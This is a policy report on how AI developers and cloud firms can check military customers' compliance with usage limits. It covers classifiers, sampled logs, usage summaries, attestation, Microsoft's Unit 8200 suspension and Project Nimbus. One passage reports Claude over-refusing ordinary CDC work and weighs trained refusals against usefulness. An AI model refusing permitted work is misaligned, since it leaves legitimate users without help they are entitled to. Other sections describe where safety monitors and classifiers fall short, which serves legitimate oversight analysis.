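A developer has the most control when it hosts the model itself. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both on a Friday night, according to Masnick, who runs Techdirt. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful* reports that the government later lifted the restrictions, ending a weeks-long dispute. Anthropic was responding to a government order, and no customer had broken its terms, but the episode shows how quickly a host can withdraw a model. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems.

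When a partner hosts the model in a classified cloud, the developer's control depends on the contract and the system's design. Anthropic had almost no control, while OpenAI says it has a good deal. The cloud company runs the computers, so it may be able to cut off a customer when the developer can't, but it may have no right to do so and may not want to.

If the customer runs the model on its own machines, whether edge devices or an agency's data center, no outside company is involved after delivery. The developer learns only what the customer chooses to report. It can stop providing updates and support, and it can sue if it has a contract with the customer, but the model keeps working in the meantime.

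Open weights leave the developer with the least control, because it usually doesn't know who has a copy or how they have changed it.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What it can block | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Prompts and answers, within its privacy terms | Single requests or whole accounts | The model, within hours |
| Hosted in a partner's classified cloud | Claude Gov: nothing directly. OpenAI: enough to verify its red lines, by its own account | Claude Gov: nothing after deployment. OpenAI: requests that its safety stack catches, by its own account | Future versions; a running model only if the contract and the host allow it |
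| Run on the customer's own machines | Only what the customer reports | Nothing after delivery | Updates and support |
| Open weights | Only what users make public | Nothing after release | Future versions, but no copy that someone has already downloaded |

The table doesn't include refusals that the developer trained into the model. In the first three arrangements, these refusals work without further action by the developer. They are less dependable with open weights because users can modify the model.

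By this measure, Claude Gov was more like software on the customer's own machines than a normal cloud service, even though Amazon hosted it. Readers can therefore learn little about a developer's control from the word "cloud" unless the developer also explains who operates the monitoring and who can read the results.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of a military-use ban involved open weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a June paper by Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had further trained an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions.

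Meta replied that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorized and violated its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. The project did violate the license, but Meta had no way to stop it. Meta couldn't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have had little chance of success.

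The breach became public only because the researchers described their work in a paper. If they had kept it secret, Meta would probably never have learned of it. The case therefore can't show how often armed forces ignore such licenses, because breaches that are kept secret go undetected.

Meta has no better view of what US defense agencies and allied governments do with the copies it now lets them use. Its ban on military use also matters less to China's army than it once did. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open weights of its R1 model under the standard MIT license, which doesn't restrict military use. A Chinese military laboratory can now build on a strong domestic model without violating its license terms.

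### Refusals that travel with the model

A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model can still rely on the refusals it trained into the model's weights. These refusals work without a monitor, a contract with the agency or cleared staff. For Anthropic, they were the only technical limit that still worked after deployment.

A model's refusals are most useful when a request is wrong whoever makes it. Few requests in military and intelligence work are like that, because legality usually depends on facts outside the prompt. An analyst might ask a model to list everyone who visited an address in the past month. That could be lawful if a judge had issued a warrant or if the address was a foreign army's headquarters, and unlawful if it was a mosque in Ohio and the agency had no authority to investigate anyone there. The model can't inspect a warrant, so it has to rely on what the user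 tells it, and someone misusing the system has a reason to lie or leave out relevant facts.

A prompt also may not show whether a model is part of an autonomous weapon. A request to rank vehicles in a video by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a missile will act on it at once. Refusing all such requests would also block the targeting help that Anthropic's terms allowed, but accepting them could let the model be used in an autonomous weapon.

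Refusals can stop legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't describe the refused prompts, but questions about how a dangerous germ spreads would be an obvious example. Such a question may deserve caution when it comes from a stranger, but answering it is part of the agency's job. The commercial model was trained for the general public and couldn't reliably distinguish the agency's questions from a stranger's.

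Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The government's lawyers still repeatedly cited the incident as evidence that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. Although the incident was weak evidence of sabotage, it was good evidence that a refusal can hinder a government user who has broken no rule.

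One solution is to train a separate model for each kind of customer, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. If a model runs only on a classified network, the developer can train it on the assumption that its users have clearances and official duties, so it can help with work that would look alarming elsewhere. But this makes the model less useful for enforcing a red line. The people most able to conduct mass domestic surveillance are officials with clearances and access to the data, and a model trained to trust them is less likely to refuse. If Anthropic trained the model to trust them less, the kind of mistake that affected the disease agency would return.

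Refusals trained into a model are also hard to correct. If Congress changed the surveillance laws, a developer with its own safety stack could adjust a filter in days, but Anthropic would have to train a replacement for Claude Gov, and the Pentagon would have to test and install it. Those tests would also show whether the new model refused too much, and if it did, the Pentagon could choose a competitor's model.

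Finally, the government can treat a model's refusals as a defect in the supplier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the D.C. Circuit noted the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas worried at the May hearing about an unpredictable model. His concern is reasonable because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will perform its task. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by telling the customer in advance which tasks its model will refuse and letting the customer test those refusals. The Pentagon might still decline to buy the model because of its "any lawful use" policy.

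## Ways to check that a customer keeps to the terms

If a developer can't see how an agency uses its model, someone else could check, such as an auditor with a security clearance or a government inspector. Software could do some of the checking. The checker needs evidence to examine, and the findings need consequences, or the agency can ignore them. Researchers have built and tested many parts of such a system, mostly for commercial services, but no published contract shows a military customer accepting a complete one.

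### Classifiers on prompts and answers

If a classifier scores a prompt or answer as likely to break a rule, the system can block the request or send it to a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute to check signals inside the model, and passes anything suspicious to a second stage that uses more. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

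When violations are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose users send 10 million prompts, 100 of them violations, and a classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer finds one violation in roughly every 112 flags. At two minutes a flag, the review takes about 340 hours. The half-million people who use GenAI.mil nearly every day would send 10 million prompts in a working week if each sent four a day. The Pentagon could easily afford the eight or nine full-time reviewers it would then need.

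The calculation assumes that the error rates hold for military work and that a reviewer can recognize a violation from the text. The 0.1% rate is double Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05%, but their traffic came from Anthropic's ordinary users, and military prompts are full of specialist language about weapons and targets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier version wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of harmless chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set. At 1.5%, the same 10 million prompts would produce about 150,000 false flags. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink.

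Secrecy also makes a classifier hard to build and test. Anthropic dealt with this problem when it developed a nuclear weapons classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US arsenal. The agency couldn't share classified details, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. So the agency wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms.

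That test was too small to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. It used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Even if all of them had been harmless and none had been flagged, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

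An intelligence agency could help build a surveillance classifier the same way, without revealing an operation. But it would be listing the warning signs of its own misconduct, while the nuclear agency was helping to catch other people. The intelligence agency would also have to let someone outside its chain of command receive the alerts.

### Logs that auditors can sample

A cleared auditor could instead read a sample of prompts and answers afterwards. The auditor first has to know that nobody has edited the log. Engineers solve this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record and that changes if anyone alters the record. In the design in *Mandato* (2026), each new hash depends on the record and on the hash before it:

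h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the new record and H is the hash function. Anyone who changes an old record therefore breaks the chain from that point on. The system also seals and timestamps batches of records, so the operator can't rebuild the chain later without detection. For sensitive details, it can store only a hash and let the operator disclose the text if an auditor needs it.

How many logs an auditor has to read depends on how rare violations are. If a share p of the logs record a violation, the chance that n randomly chosen logs include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one violation in every 1,000 logs, an auditor who reads 3,000 random logs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. If violations are as rare as in the classifier example, 100 in 10 million, the same sample gives only a 3% chance, and the auditor would need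 to read about 300,000 logs to reach 95%.

Reading a random sample of prompts works well for finding widespread misuse but often misses rare misuse, which a classifier is better at finding. An auditor could use both methods by reading the prompts the classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. That sample would also show how much the classifier misses.

The formula assumes that the auditor chooses the sample, the log is complete, and the auditor recognizes every violation from its text. An auditor who recognized only half of the violations would have a 78% chance of finding one in 3,000 logs, not 95%. Ensuring that the log is complete is a separate technical problem, because a hash chain can't reveal a prompt that was never logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips,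 but leaves open how to judge whether the recorded work complies with a rule.

The FBI provides an example of cleared auditors reviewing secret searches. Its staff search communications gathered under Section 702 for information about Americans, and the Justice Department reviews those searches. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the department found 98.6% of them compliant, a figure that appears in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Congress had ordered that review after years of improper searches. After Congress tightened the rules in 2024, most of the improper searches came from administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

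According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the intelligence agencies, the Justice Department reports every violation at the FBI to the surveillance court and to Congress, and the employee involved immediately loses access to the raw data.

The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI logged. Just Security points out that the bureau failed to track all its searches for Americans' information in 2024 and 2025, so nobody knows the true total. Self-reporting is even less reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits agencies for Congress, examined FBI "assessments", which are inquiries that need less evidence than a full investigation. The bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for these inquiries and acknowledges that this probably produces an undercount. The Justice Department audits a sample at each field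 office only about every four years.

The effect of auditing itself on behavior is hard to isolate. The inspector general concluded that widespread improper searching appeared to have ended, but the FBI had changed several practices in the same period. PCLOB, the federal privacy oversight board, credits part of the improvement to a requirement that staff get approval before certain searches. For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype of a tamper-evident log but leaves testing whether such logs change behavior to future field experiments.

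### Mass surveillance and summaries of usage

The FBI's auditors can test each search against a legal standard, but an auditor looking for mass domestic surveillance can't judge requests one at a time, because "mass" describes many requests together. The thousand requests to summarize phone records that might slip past a classifier could also come from a thousand analysts. Or one analyst might ask a model for a short program that guesses home addresses from location data and then run it on a million people's records in another system, in which case the model's log would show only a single coding request.

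Summaries of usage can reveal some patterns that are not visible in single prompts. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built after it let Claude operate a computer. A model first summarizes each exchange in a few hundred words or less. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing examples that a person can check. In the paper's example, a single request to click a button is harmless, but thousands of them may come from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

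Human reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns highly reliable in practice but harder to measure. The system detected attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't include looking for them. When Anthropic used the system to summarize conversations that the nuclear classifier had wrongly flagged, the extra context showed that they were about the news.

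Mass surveillance could be spread over many analysts, so a checker looking for it would have to group the summaries by agency, project or dataset. This would catch a thousand analysts who each worked through some of the phone records. It would probably miss a single analyst who asked for a program to do the same work, unless the summary also covered the system where the program ran.

These summaries can reveal what conversations contain, and Anthropic restricts access to them as strictly as to the original conversations. Another Anthropic system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024), tries to hide that content by grouping similar conversations and publishing only a description of each group. *Clio* estimates the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about $5,000 for 10 million at the same rate. A manager without a security clearance might learn from such a system that 40,000 conversations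 at one agency involved matching location data to home addresses, without seeing any names.

The steps that protect privacy also hide rare violations. Clio discards groups with too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private details can leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 as an example of the minimum. With that minimum, the 100 violations in the classifier illustration would disappear if they fell evenly into three groups. *Urania* (2025) uses a stricter method called differential privacy, which guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the published result, so a summary with that guarantee can't reliably expose a single breach.

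On a classified network, even a general summary of how a model is used can be secret. For example, a sudden increase in questions about one country's ports might reveal a planned operation. The government would want to review each summary before releasing it, and could withhold the ones that mattered most.

More precise terms might help more than closer monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that inspectors can verify a rule if its drafters state it as measurable properties of models, data and code. The phrase "mass surveillance" doesn't name such a property. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which he first drafted with Google in mind, Alex Turner, the researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, proposes a rule that comes closer. His rule forbids using bulk data to profile anyone the agency hasn't already identified,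 from facts about that person, as a subject of investigation.

An auditor could check whether a dataset covered many people, whether the model's output singled out individuals, and whether the agency already had a file on each of them. The auditor would need the case files as well as the prompt log, but would not have to decide how many people make surveillance "mass".

### Whether a person decided on a strike

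A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to check from the customer's requests, because a request for a ranked list of targets doesn't show whether an officer approved each strike. Any approval happens later, in other software or in a conversation.

Logs from the targeting software would help check compliance because they could show who approved a target, when, and which documents that person had opened. In his draft, Turner suggests comparing the number of recommendations with the number of reviewers, and the time spent on each decision with its complexity. He would also look at the quality of the information, the design of the screen and the pace of operations.

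An auditor can find signs that an officer approved targets hastily but can't observe whether the officer used judgment. If an officer approved 200 targets in an hour, the average of 18 seconds for each would suggest approval without real review. But 18 seconds may be enough for a target the officer studied the day before, and a ten-minute pause doesn't prove that anyone was thinking. The Senate defense bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their targeting, but those records wouldn't show why the officer approved a target.

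It is easier to check what a weapon can do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of human control in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The first is that a weapon's design must allow people to exercise judgment. The second is that the weapon must finish an attack within the time its operator intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Engineers can test for both before the weapon enters service. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, proposes ways to establish whether a system such as a drone contains AI and which functions the AI could control.

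Tests like these would suit a rule against supplying models for any weapon that can attack without approval. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contract terms restrict how the military uses a model, so a weapon with an autonomous mode might comply as long as nobody turned that mode on. A developer that wants a limit it can verify would do better to restrict the weapon's design, though this would also exclude some weapons that the military intends to use only under close supervision.

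### Proof that the approved model and filter are running

Remote attestation can give a developer evidence that a customer has replaced the approved model or turned off its filter, which logs may not show. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. When software starts there, the processor calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer then compares this hash with that of the approved software.

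Confidential computing now works on the chips that run large models. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's system covers several processors at once and encrypts the links between them. Each processor releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the technology reduces performance by less than 7% for a small language model and by close to zero for a much larger one.

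Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested attestation of a safety filter. They ran an AI agent and its filter in a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud, which could issue a signed proof for each answer. They changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the proof in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification caught every change. The sealed environment made responses 34% slower on average, and the server cost about 18 times as much, at 19 cents an hour. The language models ran outside this environment, so the proof covered the filter but not the model.

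A valid proof shows that the filter ran, but it doesn't show that the filter's decisions were right. One filter in the trial caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety. An agency could run exactly the approved model and filter and still use the model to track Americans if the filter missed those requests.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes another way to check the model, using random audits. The company that runs the model first publishes a hash of it. An auditor later sends queries as an ordinary user, then reveals who they are and demands a mathematical proof that the answers came from the model that matches the hash. The company has to store about a kilobyte of data for each token, or fragment of a word. On a classified network, the auditor would need a clearance and an account.

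These trials protected users from a dishonest provider. A developer would instead need protection from its customer, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who is checking whom. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says such hardware could be used to confirm that safeguards against military use were in place.

Attestation also suits classified work better than the other methods, because the proof doesn't have to contain readable prompts. The Pentagon would only have to let a short signed message leave the network. If it objected that the number of messages would reveal how busy a system is, it could send one a week regardless of workload.

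### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

Inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, can read classified material that a developer can't. So far, their published work on military AI has mostly examined whether the Pentagon has rules and staff, rather than how anyone used a particular model. In November 2024, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office was late with its AI policy and a plan to carry out its strategy. Other parts of the department were unsure what the office was responsible for.

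An inspector can review an AI system's outputs only if someone monitors or records them. In mid-2025, GAO asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each for *Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2026 report on the department's "Responsible AI" program. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that 10 projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026.

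The Pentagon would also struggle to staff such checks. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 positions as of February. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to hire while the department was restructuring it. A council for discussing problems with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem.

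However, more staff might not help a developer. GAO notes that Hegseth's January strategy included the demand for models without vendors' usage limits as part of responsible AI, so under the office's guidance, those limits are something to remove. An inspector general would be a better choice, provided the contract requires the agency to keep to the limit and the inspector has a copy of the contract.

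Inspectors can find faults in secret systems. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency hadn't finished a system to prevent improper searches for Americans in sensitive intelligence data. The public learned of this only after the government declassified the inspector general's report. A developer might wait just as long to learn that a customer had broken its terms.

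Congressional committees can demand documents and withhold money, which gives them more power than any auditor. They would first need to see the contracts, and Warren's July letter suggests that they had not. Courts can act only if someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or was about to. A developer with a contract could sue more easily than a member of the public, but it would need evidence of a breach. The surveillance court receives reports of improper Section 702 searches, but it has no general role in policing AI contracts.

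### What a contract would have to grant

Each method depends on access that a customer can refuse. The table suggests the minimum that a developer would have to negotiate.

| Method | Who checks | What the contract would have to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Cleared reviewers outside the user's chain of command | Delivery of alerts to the reviewers; approval to update the classifier; the agency's help with test prompts |
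| Sampled logs | A cleared auditor acceptable to both sides | Complete logs; the auditor's right to choose the sample; a note of the legal authority for each sensitive request |
| Usage summaries | Cleared staff, who report a general result to the developer | Grouping across users and offices; a deadline for the government's secrecy review |
| Decision records | The same auditor | Logs from the targeting software as well as the model |
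| Attestation | The developer's computers | Suitable chips; permission for a signed message to leave the network; a procedure for failed checks |
| Official review | An inspector general or congressional committee | A full copy of the contract; a duty to report breaches |

Turner's draft includes much of this. It would let the developer monitor the deployment continuously and have cleared staff with access to it, and a neutral auditor would verify compliance. The developer could suspend service within 72 hours of finding a reasonable basis to suspect a breach. For networks where the developer couldn't do these things, it would supply only narrow models, for tasks such as translation, under licenses that expire after 12 months. Under those rules, Anthropic could not have supplied Claude Gov for targeting as it did.

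The Pentagon would probably reject giving developers the power to suspend service, which conflicts with Trump's June memorandum. Turner expects resistance to suspensions during active operations and would let a developer restrict particular functions instead, but this could also conflict with the memorandum.

Turner also proposes that reviewers with security clearances give the company's leaders an unclassified verdict on whether a project complied. He argues that the verdict belongs to the company, so the government can't classify it. Government lawyers would likely disagree, because saying that a named agency is breaking a surveillance rule could reveal a secret program. The contract should therefore specify what a reviewer may report, even if it is only "compliant" or "not compliant".

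Under a more acceptable arrangement, only the government could cut off access. The auditor would report a breach to the agency, which would suspend the user or project responsible, as the FBI does. The auditor would send unresolved cases to an inspector general and a named congressional committee. The developer couldn't stop an operation, but it would learn whether the agency was keeping its promises before deciding whether to supply the next model. The contract would still need a specific limit for the auditor to apply. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the auditor could check only whether a use was legal, and would probably have to rely on the government's own lawyers to determine that.

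## How cloud providers have enforced their terms on military customers

The closest precedent for a developer enforcing its terms on an armed force comes from cloud computing. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government under a contract that, according to leaked documents, forbids them from disabling services in this way.

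Cloud companies mainly rent out computers, so they can't rely on refusals trained into a model. Like AI developers on classified networks, they usually don't see what a customer is doing. In Microsoft's case, its own promise to protect customers' privacy limited what it could see.

### The phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the NSA does for the United States. Its own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about moving the unit's data to Azure, the company's cloud platform. Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes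 the goal as storing "a million calls an hour" from Gaza and the West Bank.

The magazine published its findings in August 2025 with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters relied on leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That total covers the whole military, and Unit 8200's share isn't known. Three intelligence sources said the calls had helped the military plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources defended the project, saying it had prevented attacks on Israelis.

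Microsoft denied knowing about the surveillance. It told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. An Israeli intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's local subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary didn't tell headquarters what it suspected.

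### A first review that found no breach

Microsoft had already examined its Israeli business that year, after earlier press reports and employee protests. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It reported finding no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

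The ministry bought Azure as an ordinary commercial customer, so Microsoft's acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct applied to it. In May, Microsoft summarized these rules as requiring human oversight and access controls and prohibiting harm to people, without mentioning surveillance. In August, after the Guardian's article, it said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

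Microsoft admitted that in its first review it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why it missed the calls, which were on its own servers. More likely, the reviewers didn't know what to look for. They were asking a broad question about harm in Gaza and depended partly on what employees chose to tell them.

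### How Microsoft investigated without reading the data

On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with a technical consultant. Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The investigators did not open the ministry's files.

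These records can reveal a lot because cloud companies bill by usage, so they have to measure how much data a customer stores, in which region, and which services the customer runs. If an intelligence unit stored thousands of terabytes in one place and paid for software that transcribes and translates speech, an investigator who also had emails about audio files could make a good guess at the contents without listening to any calls. Microsoft has named only two pieces of its evidence, the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

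Billing records can't prove whose calls the files contain or how the unit obtained them, so Smith claimed only that the evidence "supports elements of The Guardian's reporting." AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further, reporting that the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping carry out mass surveillance. The Reuters account in Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) is closer to Smith's wording, referring to preliminary evidence that supports the media reports.

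Microsoft suspended the services anyway. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. Microsoft acted on strong suspicion and left the customer to prove its compliance, which is practical for a provider that has promised not to read the data. An AI developer could do the same if its contract allowed suspension on reasonable suspicion. But it would learn less from usage records, because text takes up little space and summarizing a wiretap takes about as much computing as summarizing a supply report.

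Microsoft's review also depended on outside reporting. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments." The storage records existed during the first review, but Microsoft didn't recognize their importance until journalists described the project.

### What Microsoft cut off, and where the data went

Smith announced the suspension on September 25, 2025, 50 days after the Guardian's article. The suspension covered specific storage and AI subscriptions of one unit, which he didn't name. Microsoft kept selling software, professional services, and other cloud and AI services, including translation, to the ministry. It also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International pointed out that the products Microsoft still supplied had security and military purposes.

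By then, Unit 8200 may have had little data left on Azure. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* cites the Guardian's finding that the unit quickly moved its archive after the first article. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) adds that the data had apparently left the Netherlands and that, according to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's final report states only that the ministry "apparently planned" a move to a competitor. The public evidence does not show that a transfer to Amazon was completed.

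In a statement after the August article, the Israeli military said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the ministry was using the company's storage in the Netherlands.

The unit probably lost money and time because of the suspension, but there is no sign that the surveillance ended. A cloud customer can copy its files before it leaves, and seven weeks' warning gave the unit a long time to do that. A military that loses access to a language model can't keep a copy of the model, but it can install a competitor's, as the Pentagon did after it dropped Claude.

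### Microsoft's second look in 2026

Microsoft kept investigating after the suspension. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that headquarters had sent a team to Israel and examined how other military units used its products. The team also looked into a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open about the defense ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, who ran the Israeli subsidiary, and several managers responsible for governance left the company, and Microsoft France temporarily took charge of the subsidiary. Microsoft confirmed Haimovich's departure but wouldn't comment further on the report.

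According to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, leaders at Microsoft headquarters feared that bodies besides Unit 8200 were secretly violating the terms, and that the Israeli branch knew or looked away. If they were right, part of Microsoft's problem was that some of its own staff had information headquarters lacked.

Microsoft published its final report in early June, with its factual findings unchanged. The company promised tougher reviews before it signs national security contracts, a commitment The National (2026) highlighted. It also said it would review its policies as circumstances change, train employees better and let them report concerns anonymously. These steps should help Microsoft learn more from its staff, but none adds technical monitoring of what customers do. The report omits the departures in Israel, as The Decoder noted.

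Microsoft's steps also included a review of how it manages security clearances for employees outside the United States. Secrecy rules could keep a cleared employee from reporting a breach, as they could with OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon, but Microsoft hasn't said that this happened in Israel. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that investigators had examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military.

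Globes reported that by May 2026, Israeli defense computing units had moved much of their cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as office software. Israel's defense ministry still expected to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale. Protest organizers thought the company had done too little, and in August they told KIRO 7 that it should end its relationship with the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

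### The terms of Project Nimbus

Microsoft could suspend services partly because it had lost the competition for Project Nimbus, and its work for Israel stayed under separate contracts. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* reported that Israel chose the two companies in 2021 to move the data of its ministries and armed forces to the cloud. The $1.2 billion contract ran for an initial seven years.

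In December 2020, before Google bid on Israel's Project Nimbus contract, one of the company's lawyers warned executives in an email that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He added that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel breached the rules on permitted use. The Intercept published the email in *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

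In a confidential report from the following month, Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Israeli agencies could use the services for any reason that didn't violate the law applying to them. This is close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use", with Israeli law as the standard. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. By 2022, The Intercept had found that Google's full range of cloud AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the defense ministry.

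The final contract was stricter still, according to Israeli finance ministry documents obtained by the Guardian and described in an October 2025 +972 article that The Wire republished. Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If either company did so, Israel could sue for breach of contract and impose heavy financial penalties. The finance ministry's analysis listed only three limits on Israel's use, which were not to break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

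Israeli officials had anticipated pressure on the suppliers from employees, shareholders and foreign courts. To learn of secret court orders, they added a clause that requires the companies to signal when they have handed Israeli data to another country and can't say so. The signal is a payment based on the country's dialing code, so a disclosure to the United States, whose code is +1, would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels. The payment could therefore alert the target of a secret court investigation into misuse of the cloud. Amazon said it had no process for circumventing its confidentiality obligations, and Google said any suggestion that it would evade the law was wrong. Neither company told the reporters whether it had ever sent such a signal.

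### How the contract overrides a usage policy

Google has repeatedly answered criticism of Nimbus by saying that Israeli ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". That answer would be sufficient in an ordinary cloud sale, where the customer's contract incorporates the provider's standard terms and the provider can suspend a customer who breaks them.

Under the Nimbus contract, by contrast, "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply" to the services, according to an overview that Israel published. The adjusted terms are confidential, but they may well include Google's usage policy, since a later internal report describes Israel as having agreed to it. According to the same report, however, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements will be resolved in the government's favor. Even if Google did establish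 a violation, the ban on restricting service would stop it from acting.

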